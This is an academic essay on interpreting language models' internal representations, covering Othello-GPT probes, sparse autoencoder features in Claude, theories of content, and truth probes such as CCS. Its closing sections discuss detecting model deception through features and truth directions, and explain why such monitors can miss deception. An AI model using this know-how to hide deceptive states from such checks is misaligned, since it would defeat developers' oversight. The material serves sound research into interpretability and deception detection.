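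The result makes sense in hindsight, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it. Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the same moves legal, so the model could predict legal moves without a state that meant *black*.

The colour labels weren't exactly false, though, because their accuracy depends on which vehicle we consider. A single direction tracks ownership rather than colour, but the whole activation also records whose turn it is and so carries information about both. Nanda and colleagues are wary of reading too much into a simple format, and give the example of a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that it represents distance non-linearly or squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural choice if the network is computing gravity.

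Still, the episode shows the risk of labeling representations with categories that people find familiar. Li and colleagues chose black and white because that is how people see the board. Their label passed a test for information and a test for use, even though a better one was available.

### Table look-up and patterns in the moves

Even with the right labels, a direction that tracks who owns E6 could represent several things. It might represent who owns E6, as part of a representation of the whole board. It might be part of a coarser summary of whatever determines the next legal moves. Or it might represent a pattern in the list of moves, such as "A4 was just played and B4 came up earlier", rather than anything about a board.

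Cameron Yetman uses Othello-GPT in *Representation in large language models* to argue that language models have real representations and don't just look up answers. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if four conditions hold: it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman takes the conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether each is necessary. They are meant to exclude mere correlation. A street map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing a driver does with the map depends on that information.

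A look-up table can return only the answers it already contains, so Yetman argues that a model that had merely stored lists of moves with their continuations should have failed on games from the missing opening. Othello-GPT's success on those games rules out a table of exact lists, but not a looser one that groups similar lists and gives one answer for each group. Yetman replies that such groups would themselves represent features of the input. This reply preserves the claim that Othello-GPT has representations, but it allows that they might represent only patterns in the moves.

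Yetman accepts that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, since a driver with no map might still reach a school by taking every right turn. The edits are better evidence. The list of moves stays the same during an edit, so a table mapping moves directly to predictions would keep giving the old predictions. The model also couldn't have learned the right answers for unreachable boards from examples, because no list of moves leads to them. An edit can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, but that is less of a worry here than in some of the GPT-2 cases, because the researchers trained their probes only to read positions from ordinary games and didn't search for directions that would produce the output they wanted.

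The probe scores also look good beside what anyone could get from the moves alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe by how much of the room it fills between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, supply figures for Othello on a scale where 0 means always guessing a square's most common state and 1 means no errors. A linear probe that saw only the raw list of moves scored 0.792, and one that read a trained model's activations scored 0.975. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 1, and the activations fill

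(0.975 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) ≈ 88%

of the room above the floor. The network has worked out something about the board that a simple reading of the moves misses.

The case against table look-up is strong only for the model trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which the championship version would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

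In 2024, a team that reverse-engineered Othello-GPT concluded that it probably works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small area, rather than one general procedure. One neuron becomes active if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the internal record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The team found that this rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. Later layers contain other local rules. According to *From States to Dynamics*, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found neurons that check for trapped discs mostly in layers 5 and 6.

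These findings are about how the network arrives at its record of the board, not what the record is about. People use different tricks for mental arithmetic and still end up with a number that stands for the sum. The rule for A4 also provides a natural example of error. If B4 actually belongs to the player about to move, the neuron shifts the record the wrong way, and later layers usually correct it. These corrections make more sense if the record is about who owns the squares, because a record that stood only for "A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied" would have been correct from the start.

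### The whole board or only the next moves

Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next move. If a disc doesn't affect which moves are legal this turn, the model's activations could omit it without making any prediction worse, because the model receives the full list of moves again next turn. It might therefore represent only as much of the board as it needs to predict the next move.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence in how such models learn new tasks. On Yetman's account this is a fair test, because a state that represents the board should help with anything that depends on the board. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in Othello-GPT, and four other types of network on Othello games. They then fine-tuned each one on 100 datasets of 100 examples. Each dataset assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board,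 so lists of moves that led to the same board had the same label. After fine-tuning, a model that relies on a representation of the board should predict the same label for different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different labels for different boards.

Vafa and colleagues scored how well a transformer treated the same board alike and how well it told different boards apart, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. After training on Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure, no better than the 0.71 of a network without that training. Its score on the second fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The second score was lower for pairs of boards that allow the same legal moves (0.46) than for pairs that allow different ones (0.63), so the model tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. They also fine-tuned Mamba, a different type of network, to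 output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the boards it produced frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones.

The same study contains evidence on the other side. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to say whether black or white had more discs, Othello training raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. A list of legal moves doesn't show who has more discs, so the model must have carried over more than that. It might also lump together boards that allow the same moves simply because those boards probably resemble each other in other ways.

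The board's location in the network may explain part of the conflict. Fine-tuning of this kind takes its answers from the end of the network. Brodjian and colleagues edited their own Othello model at each stage. The edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of its eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards, by which point the model had apparently stopped using the board and was computing legal moves. A network could therefore represent every square of the board in its middle layers and still have a bias towards legal moves at the end.

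Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on Othello with altered rules. In one variant, discs never flip, so every game fills in the same checkerboard, and a disc's colour depends only on its square. A linear probe could read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but edits along the probe's direction had almost no effect. On a scale from −1, where the predictions fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited one, the best such edit scored −0.95. The same method scored +0.82 under the normal rules. It scored only +0.35 in a variant where discs do flip but a player may move next to any of their own discs. A second method, which overwrites the activation with one computed from the desired board, still succeeded in that variant, so a model may have a usable board even when edits along a probe's direction fail.

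They explain the pattern with an idea from physics, the *causal state*, which is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. On the checkerboard, a summary can leave out colour and predict just as well. They suggest that under the normal rules, few summaries simpler than the board would do so. This hypothesis is about what would be useful for the model to learn, and it supports tracking the whole board, because a disc that doesn't matter now may matter three turns later.

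All these experiments score an edit by the next legal moves, and Brodjian and colleagues skip any edit that would leave those moves unchanged, so the edits don't directly test discs that don't matter this turn. Probes do read those squares accurately, but that shows only that the information is there. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board even from a single-layer model, but edits to very shallow models often don't work.

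*MetaOthello*, a 2026 study that Brodjian and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence. It examined one transformer trained on several variants of Othello and found that the variants largely share one representation of the board. Probes trained on one variant could steer the model in another. The same board allows different moves under different rules, so a state that stood for who owns a square would be useful in every variant, while one that stood only for the legal moves would be of little use across them.

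Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the model often has the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and its record of the board becomes less accurate. As the board fills up from there, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the model could perhaps use a simpler method. But it still uses its record of the board to some extent, since editing that record after move 30 cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

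Probes can't settle which of the two contents is right, because they can decode both. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations after layer 5 separate legal moves from illegal ones, and also distinguish kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square or out of turn. They leave for future work whether changing these activations would change the model's moves. The evidence best supports a set of directions that each represent the ownership of one square, at least until the endgame. There is weaker evidence that the model represents the board as a whole and treats the same position the same way whatever moves led to it.

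### When the answers are known

Recognizing what a representation stands for is about as easy in Othello as it could be. A program supplies the correct board for every activation and the correct moves for every edit. The rules are short enough that researchers can list the serious rival contents and work out where they would differ. But a second team had to find the right labels, and researchers still disagree about the whole board four years after the first study. Recognition is harder for a state that seems to stand for a bridge or for truth, because nobody has a program that computes the right answer.

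The case has nevertheless long been cited as evidence for larger claims. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who cited the study by Li and colleagues to support the conclusion that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts this if "understanding" means using the internal board, which the experiments showed the model does. But the experiments tested only whether the model could reason well with a map it already had, not whether it could make a new one.

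Othello-GPT gives the most support to theories that tie content to use. Later layers respond to a change along the direction for E6 as they should if the disc on E6 had changed color, even on boards that no game could reach. An interpretivist could cite the same results, because we can predict what the model will do after edits that were absent from its training by treating it as keeping track of a board.

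Informational theories also fit, but they don't rule out a rival interpretation. The direction for E6 correlates with who owns E6, and equally well with the moves so far being one of the many sequences that leave E6 with the player about to move. In legal games the two always occur together, just as a picture of a horse is always also an arrangement of pixels, so no probe trained on legal games can distinguish them.

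On theories that ground content in function, what these states represent depends largely on how one describes what training selected for. Training could have given them the function of tracking squares, or only of supporting legal moves, and the experiments are consistent with both.

There is also a hint of structural likeness. When Li and colleagues plotted the probe weights for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, roughly in the shape of the board. However, an untrained network showed a jumbled version of the same grid, and none of these experiments tests whether later layers use the arrangement.

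## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude

The Othello researchers could train a probe for each of the 64 squares, but nobody could train a probe for each thing a model of general text might represent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead began by breaking the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized language model, into millions of features, and only afterwards asked what each one stood for. The most famous of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

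### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. It takes an activation **a** from one layer of the model and computes a strength for each feature *i*:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, **u**ᵢ·**a** + *b*ᵢ)

This is like a linear probe's score with negative values replaced by zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activation. It multiplies a direction **v**ᵢ for each feature by that feature's strength, and adds the results to a constant **c**:

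**â** = **c** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + …

Training adjusts **u**, *b*, **v** and **c** to reduce the average of this loss over many activations:

loss = |**a** − **â**|² + λ(*f*₁|**v**₁| + *f*₂|**v**₂| + …)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. This penalty usually leads the autoencoder, which could otherwise simply copy its input, to describe an activation with few features. The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers hope that directions which give short descriptions will also be understandable to people.

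Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token (a word or piece of a word). Their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

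At this stage a feature is identified only by a number. To label it, a person or a language model describes what the passages that activate it most have in common, and researchers then score the description on new text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. Random guessing would score 0.5.

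### What activates the feature and what it does

The bridge feature's strongest activations nearly all occur on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the feature's label fitted the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The strong activations got high ratings, while some weaker ones occurred on references to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

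They also tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they showed, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. These results rule out some simple alternatives for what the feature represents, such as the English words "Golden Gate".

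The weak activations are harder to interpret. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the feature's activations occur on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the strongest ones affect the model most. But if a later part of the network combines weak activations of the bridge feature with other features, a label based on the strong ones will not explain what that part does. Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring whether the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up. A feature for something narrower, such as the bridge as a tourist sight, could get high ratings for every strong activation and still miss many mentions of the bridge.

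All of this is evidence about what information the feature carries. To test whether the model uses that information, Templeton and colleagues steered the model, fixing the feature's strength at a chosen value while the model ran. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then let the public try a steered version, and its *Golden Gate Claude* announcement describes how the model's responses began to focus on the bridge.

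Another feature from the study shows why both kinds of evidence are needed. It activated on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in code in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also activated on division by zero and other mistakes in code. Templeton and colleagues say that this shows only that the feature responds to bugs. When they set its activation high on correct code, the model output an error message for an error that wasn't there. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

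But ten times the feature's natural maximum is far outside the model's normal range. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that steering is somewhat artificial and often makes a model produce nonsense or repeat a single word. An intervention can also work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in the BERT and GPT-2 cases.

The evidence is better for a feature that responds to functions that add numbers. By the study's estimates, it was among the ten features that contributed most when the model worked out the result of code containing an addition. Setting its activation high on code that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3 and explain that the function returns a sum. So there is evidence that this feature affects the model's output both in normal operation and under intervention.

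### Conceptual role theory

According to conceptual role theory, a state's content depends on which states lead to it, which states it leads to, and what conclusions it supports in combination with others. The usual example is the word "and". If someone infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", then the symbol they use means *and*, whatever it looks like. The theory is attractive for such words because nothing in the world causes thoughts of *and* in the way that horses cause thoughts of horses. Some versions count only links inside the system, while others also count its links to perception and action.

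If conceptual role theory is right, the bridge feature stands for the bridge because of its links to states for things such as San Francisco, suspension cables and traffic. Lists of top examples show little about these links, and steering shows only their eventual effect on the output. Grindrod describes later work by Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues (2025) that traced some of the intermediate links. When a model has to complete "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", features for capitals and for states become active, then one for Texas, and together they make "Austin" more likely. This evidence is more relevant to conceptual role theory because it shows a feature combining with others to contribute to a conclusion.

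A well-known edit from 2022 provides evidence from effects alone. Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They treated a weight matrix *W* in one of the middle layers as a store of facts. The pattern **k** that the network computes at the end of the words "Eiffel Tower" acts as a key, and the product *W***k** is the value that the matrix returns for later layers to use. They searched for a value **v** that would make the model say "Rome", and changed the matrix to return it. The simplest change that does this is

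*W*′ = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**·**k**)

Multiplying *W*′ by **k** gives exactly **v**. For any other key **k**′, the output moves by (**v** − *W***k**) times (**k**·**k**′)/(**k**·**k**). The output for a key at right angles to **k** doesn't change, but the output for a similar key moves part of the way towards Rome. Meng and colleagues used a refined version that changes the outputs for common keys less.

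The edited model gave consistent answers to reworded prompts, so the edit had changed more than one sentence. But Meng and colleagues found that such edits work in only one direction. A model stores the association from the Space Needle to Seattle separately from the reverse, and changing both takes two edits. Edits can also change unrelated associations. In 2023, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a model to put the Louvre in Rome and found that it then associated Barack Obama with Rome too. In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that the method Meng's team had used to locate facts was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit.

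A conceptual role theorist should take these failures seriously. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will normally also believe that Rome has the Eiffel Tower, and will have no new opinions about Obama. If the edited model produces only some of the right conclusions and adds some wrong ones, the edit may have changed an association between phrases rather than a belief about the tower. People also fail to draw obvious conclusions, so the theorist has to specify how many such failures are compatible with having the belief.

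### Holism and whether features undermine it

The edit also illustrates the main problem for conceptual role theory. After a successful edit, it is natural to say that the model still represents the Eiffel Tower but is now wrong about where it is. But if every link helps to fix content, changing the link to Paris changes what the state is about, and the model no longer has a false belief about the same tower. This follows from *holism*, the view that the content of each state depends on its relations to all or most of the others. Holism also seems to imply that two people who know different facts about the Golden Gate Bridge can't have the same thought about it.

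One solution is to let only some links count, such as the link from "bachelor" to "unmarried". But W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that we can't distinguish truths of meaning like this one from ordinary facts without circular reasoning. Another solution is to say that people with different beliefs have similar contents, even if not identical ones. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no usable notion of similarity, because any measure depends on how the comparison is set up.

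Grindrod sees a possible answer to this objection in language models. The view is related to conceptual role theory, which holds that words get their meanings from their relations to other words, but here the relation is similarity rather than inference. A model represents each word as a point in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Two models may have spaces with different numbers of dimensions, so their coordinates can't be compared directly. But we can check whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in both. If "king" lies close to "queen" and "prince" in each, the models represent it similarly to that extent.

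Sparse autoencoders seem to support an alternative to holism. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its activation contains features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, not because it lies close to "queen". Each feature might then have its meaning independently of the rest, which would make holism false. One could even argue that the features must have independent meanings, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activation by adding them together.

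Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could rebuild all the words from a limited stock of columns, but we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean. Rebuilding an activation from parts doesn't show that the parts are units of meaning either. Features often have sensible labels, which is better evidence, but Grindrod finds that the labels rarely look like ingredients of word meanings. When a one-layer model processed the words "growing grim" from *Moby-Dick*, four features accounted for nearly all of the activation at "growing". They were for forms of the word "grow", the ending "-ing", words that predict "me" or "my", and verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature contributes the most, and it is hardly simpler than the word itself.

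Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, so holism still applies. This view requires a countable set of features, but there are infinitely many directions between any two. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing, just as we wouldn't expect a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning.

The nearest-neighbour test is also harder to extend from words to features because features have no spelling. We can look up "king" in two models because it is spelled the same way in both. Before we can compare the neighbours of features, we need to know which feature in one model corresponds to which in the other. Labels could provide the match, but only if they are reliable.

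### How much a good label shows

In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a reason for doubt in a study of single neurons in BERT. They collected the sentences that activated a neuron most from several text datasets. The top sentences within one dataset often had an obvious theme, but the same neuron could appear to have a different theme in another dataset. This is partly because each dataset fills only some regions of activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction tend to come from one small region, and sentences from one region resemble one another whatever the direction represents. The evidence for the bridge feature's label is stronger, because the label also held for pictures and for languages other than English.

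A harder test applies the whole procedure to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each label, it judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they fed a Pythia model fresh noise for every token, so that no word had a consistent effect, and the scores fell to nearly chance.

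The likely reason is that text already has a structure which random weights partly preserve. If the word "bridge" always produces the same input, it will produce a recognisable pattern in later layers, whatever the weights are, that an autoencoder can find. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the models with random weights most still responded to only one or a few.

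*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is consistent with this. It compared features from trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia model and found only slight similarity, which it attributes to simple features such as those for single tokens. Earlier studies had also found that scores could distinguish trained models from random ones, but they tested a one-layer language model and models of chess. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found more in trained networks than in random ones. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, so it isn't a single-token feature, and their result is weaker evidence against its label than against labels in general.

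Theories of content also have different implications for the random networks. In an untrained network, a feature that responds to one word carries information about that word, so a simple informational theory implies that the feature represents the word. But the feature has not acquired a function through training, and the network does nothing useful with it. Anyone who thinks that such a network represents nothing needs a theory on which representation requires more than carrying information.

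Korznikov and colleagues restricted the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. The labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The restricted autoencoder also did as well as the normal one (0.73 versus 0.72) on a test that resembles the Eiffel Tower edit. In this test, researchers swap feature strengths between "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model says Paris is in Japan, and check that it still says people in Paris speak French.

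The restriction was loose, however, because a direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. If **r** is the starting direction and **t** is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, then 0.8**r** + 0.6**t** is allowed, and its cosine with **t** is 0.6. That is a substantial resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, scores on the Paris test fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So learning the directions helps, but a good score on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

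### Different seeds and different sizes

If an autoencoder discovers the features that a model really has, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They matched the features of the two autoencoders once by their **u** directions and once by their **v** directions, using an algorithm that maximized overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

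By this standard, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42%. Across nine Pythia autoencoders trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. These unmatched features were harder to label on average, but some had very good labels. One label, for definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91.

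Other studies had reported much more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier results of more than 90% agreement for the language model GPT-2. Those autoencoders were smaller and used the kind of loss given above, whereas the new ones kept a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older kind is more stable, but found that agreement falls as autoencoders get larger. The Claude study used the older kind at a far larger size, so we can't tell from these figures whether another run would have found the same bridge feature.

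*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gave a more reassuring explanation of the disagreement. Across many models and types of autoencoder, the features that reappeared from one seed to the next carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Features that did not reappear had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They weren't just noise, though, because groups of them covered the same few dimensions every time. Two autoencoders can find that activations vary within the same plane and still describe that plane with different pairs of axes. The plane is then a better candidate for the vehicle than either axis, and a label for one axis describes how the autoencoder divided the plane as much as it describes the model.

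An autoencoder's size also affects which features it finds, even without a change of seed. In the Claude study, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Larger autoencoders may also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Grindrod gives the example of a small autoencoder with five features for *circle*, *square*, *red*, *blue* and *green*, and a larger one with six features such as *blue square* and *red circle*.

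The loss function favours combined features. Suppose *blue* and *square* lie along directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. Representing it with two separate features takes a strength of 1 each, which adds 2λ to the loss. A single *blue square* feature, with a direction of length 1 halfway between the two, gives the same activation at a strength of √2 and adds only about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with enough features will therefore tend to learn *blue square*, even if the model keeps colour and shape separate. For the same reason, a feature can have gaps. If there is already a feature for the name "Lily", an autoencoder may learn one for women's names other than "Lily", so that only one of the two has to be active at a time.

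In *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues defend the hope that there are right answers to find. They argue that if a limited number of hidden variables generate the data, and only a few are active at once, a network trained to classify that data can recover the variables as directions. Under further conditions, a suitable method can identify each variable. They acknowledge that the assumption that the world has such a set of variables is controversial.

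Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders in a case where the assumption is true. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 of them in use at a time. When all the directions were equally common, one type of autoencoder found 99.9% of them. Another explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best type found 43% and the other three found between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common. So a correct list of features can exist even if current methods miss most of it, and disagreement between autoencoders doesn't prove that there is no such list.

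### The strong feature hypothesis

Much early work with autoencoders seemed to assume what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, which says that everything a network computes breaks down into directions, each with a meaning people could understand on its own. The weaker claim that networks represent many things along directions has good support. The strong version matters for safety because it suggests that people could check a model simply by listing all its features and confirming that none is dangerous.

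One objection is that some features may play roles in the computation that correspond to nothing in the text. Suppose a network repeats an operation several times, and one direction counts the repetitions. The inputs that activate it most might be about cooking, tax law and football. A labeller looking at them would either find no pattern or pick out an accidental one. According to conceptual role theory, the direction still represents the number of repetitions so far, because of how its activation changes and what it makes the network do next. Examining the top inputs fails to reveal this content, but researchers could still find it by tracing the direction's causes and effects.

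A second objection is that some knowledge may not belong to any feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can know something tacitly, through its dispositions to act, without a state that represents it. A chess program might choose a move because it has searched millions of continuations. It records which move it chose, but it need not have a state that represents why the move is good. In that case, even a complete and correctly labelled list of its features would leave out something important about how it chooses moves.

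Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single right decomposition, based on a comparison with the life sciences. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the real level, and an explanation in terms of cells doesn't make one in terms of organs false. Similarly, a few broad features might be best for controlling a model's output, and many narrow ones for understanding how it generalises. On this view, feature splitting is not a sign of failure. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion from their own results, and recommend treating a set of features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

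Under this kind of pluralism, some labels are still better than others. A feature for San Francisco and eleven narrower ones can all be real, as a city and its districts are, but each has its own causes and effects, and a label that gets them wrong is wrong on any decomposition. Pluralism does, however, rule out a finished list of features. Developers who find a feature for deception and confirm its effect by steering have learned something about the model. But if they find no such feature in the set they search, the model may still be able to deceive, because another seed, a larger autoencoder or a different method might have revealed one in the same activations.

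## The search for a direction that stands for truth

To tell whether a model is deceiving someone, developers need to know what it represents as true as well as what it outputs. Several teams have searched models' activations for a direction that stands for truth. If there were one, a statement's score along it would show whether the model represented the statement as true, even when the model's output was false.

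*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect such a direction in a model trained only to predict text. It argues that the model needs some internal record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is fairly likely to add that people used to believe this, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to go on to other planets.

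### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the statements from tables of facts. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false version by taking the number from another row. They trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and always tested it on a topic they had left out of training.

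At the best layer, the probe averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, and 83% on the newer Llama 2 7B. Guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT to classify the sentences, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave only 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, the probe reached at most 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the threshold for calling a sentence true.

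Leaving out a topic tests whether the probe has learned something more general than facts about cities, but all the topics used similar sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on a larger Llama model and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, accuracy fell from 82.1% on scientific facts to 37.3% on their negations. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so the word had some effect on these probes, but too little to bring accuracy up to chance. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 56.8%.

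The original probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easily verified online", "commonly believed" and "believed by person X". Better data can rule out some of these, but researchers have to check a statement before they can label it, so "true and verifiable" will fit any set of correctly labelled statements. The original data also included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Labelling errors of this kind favour a probe for common belief.

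### Looking for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. They give the model each question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record both activations. They subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't just detect which word came last.

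A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the answer is right, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no". Training reduces the sum of two losses:

consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5, but its confidence loss would be 0.25. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the consistency loss is still zero and the confidence loss is 0.0025. Swapping the two probabilities changes neither loss, so the losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's accuracy can't be below 50%.

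Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. One test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to recover correct answers from the model's activations even when its output was wrong. However, Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop rather than the false answers.

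CCS can be seen as applying conceptual role theory to truth. It looks for a state that behaves under negation as truth should, much as the theory identifies *and* by the inferences it supports. The difficulty is that many other properties behave in the same way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Let *h* be any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

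consistency loss = (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = 0

confidence loss = min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0

This probe has a perfect score and sorts questions by their number of letters. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Such a probe can be linear only if the activations contain a suitable direction.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS training finds. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their starting weights, sorted the prompts by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

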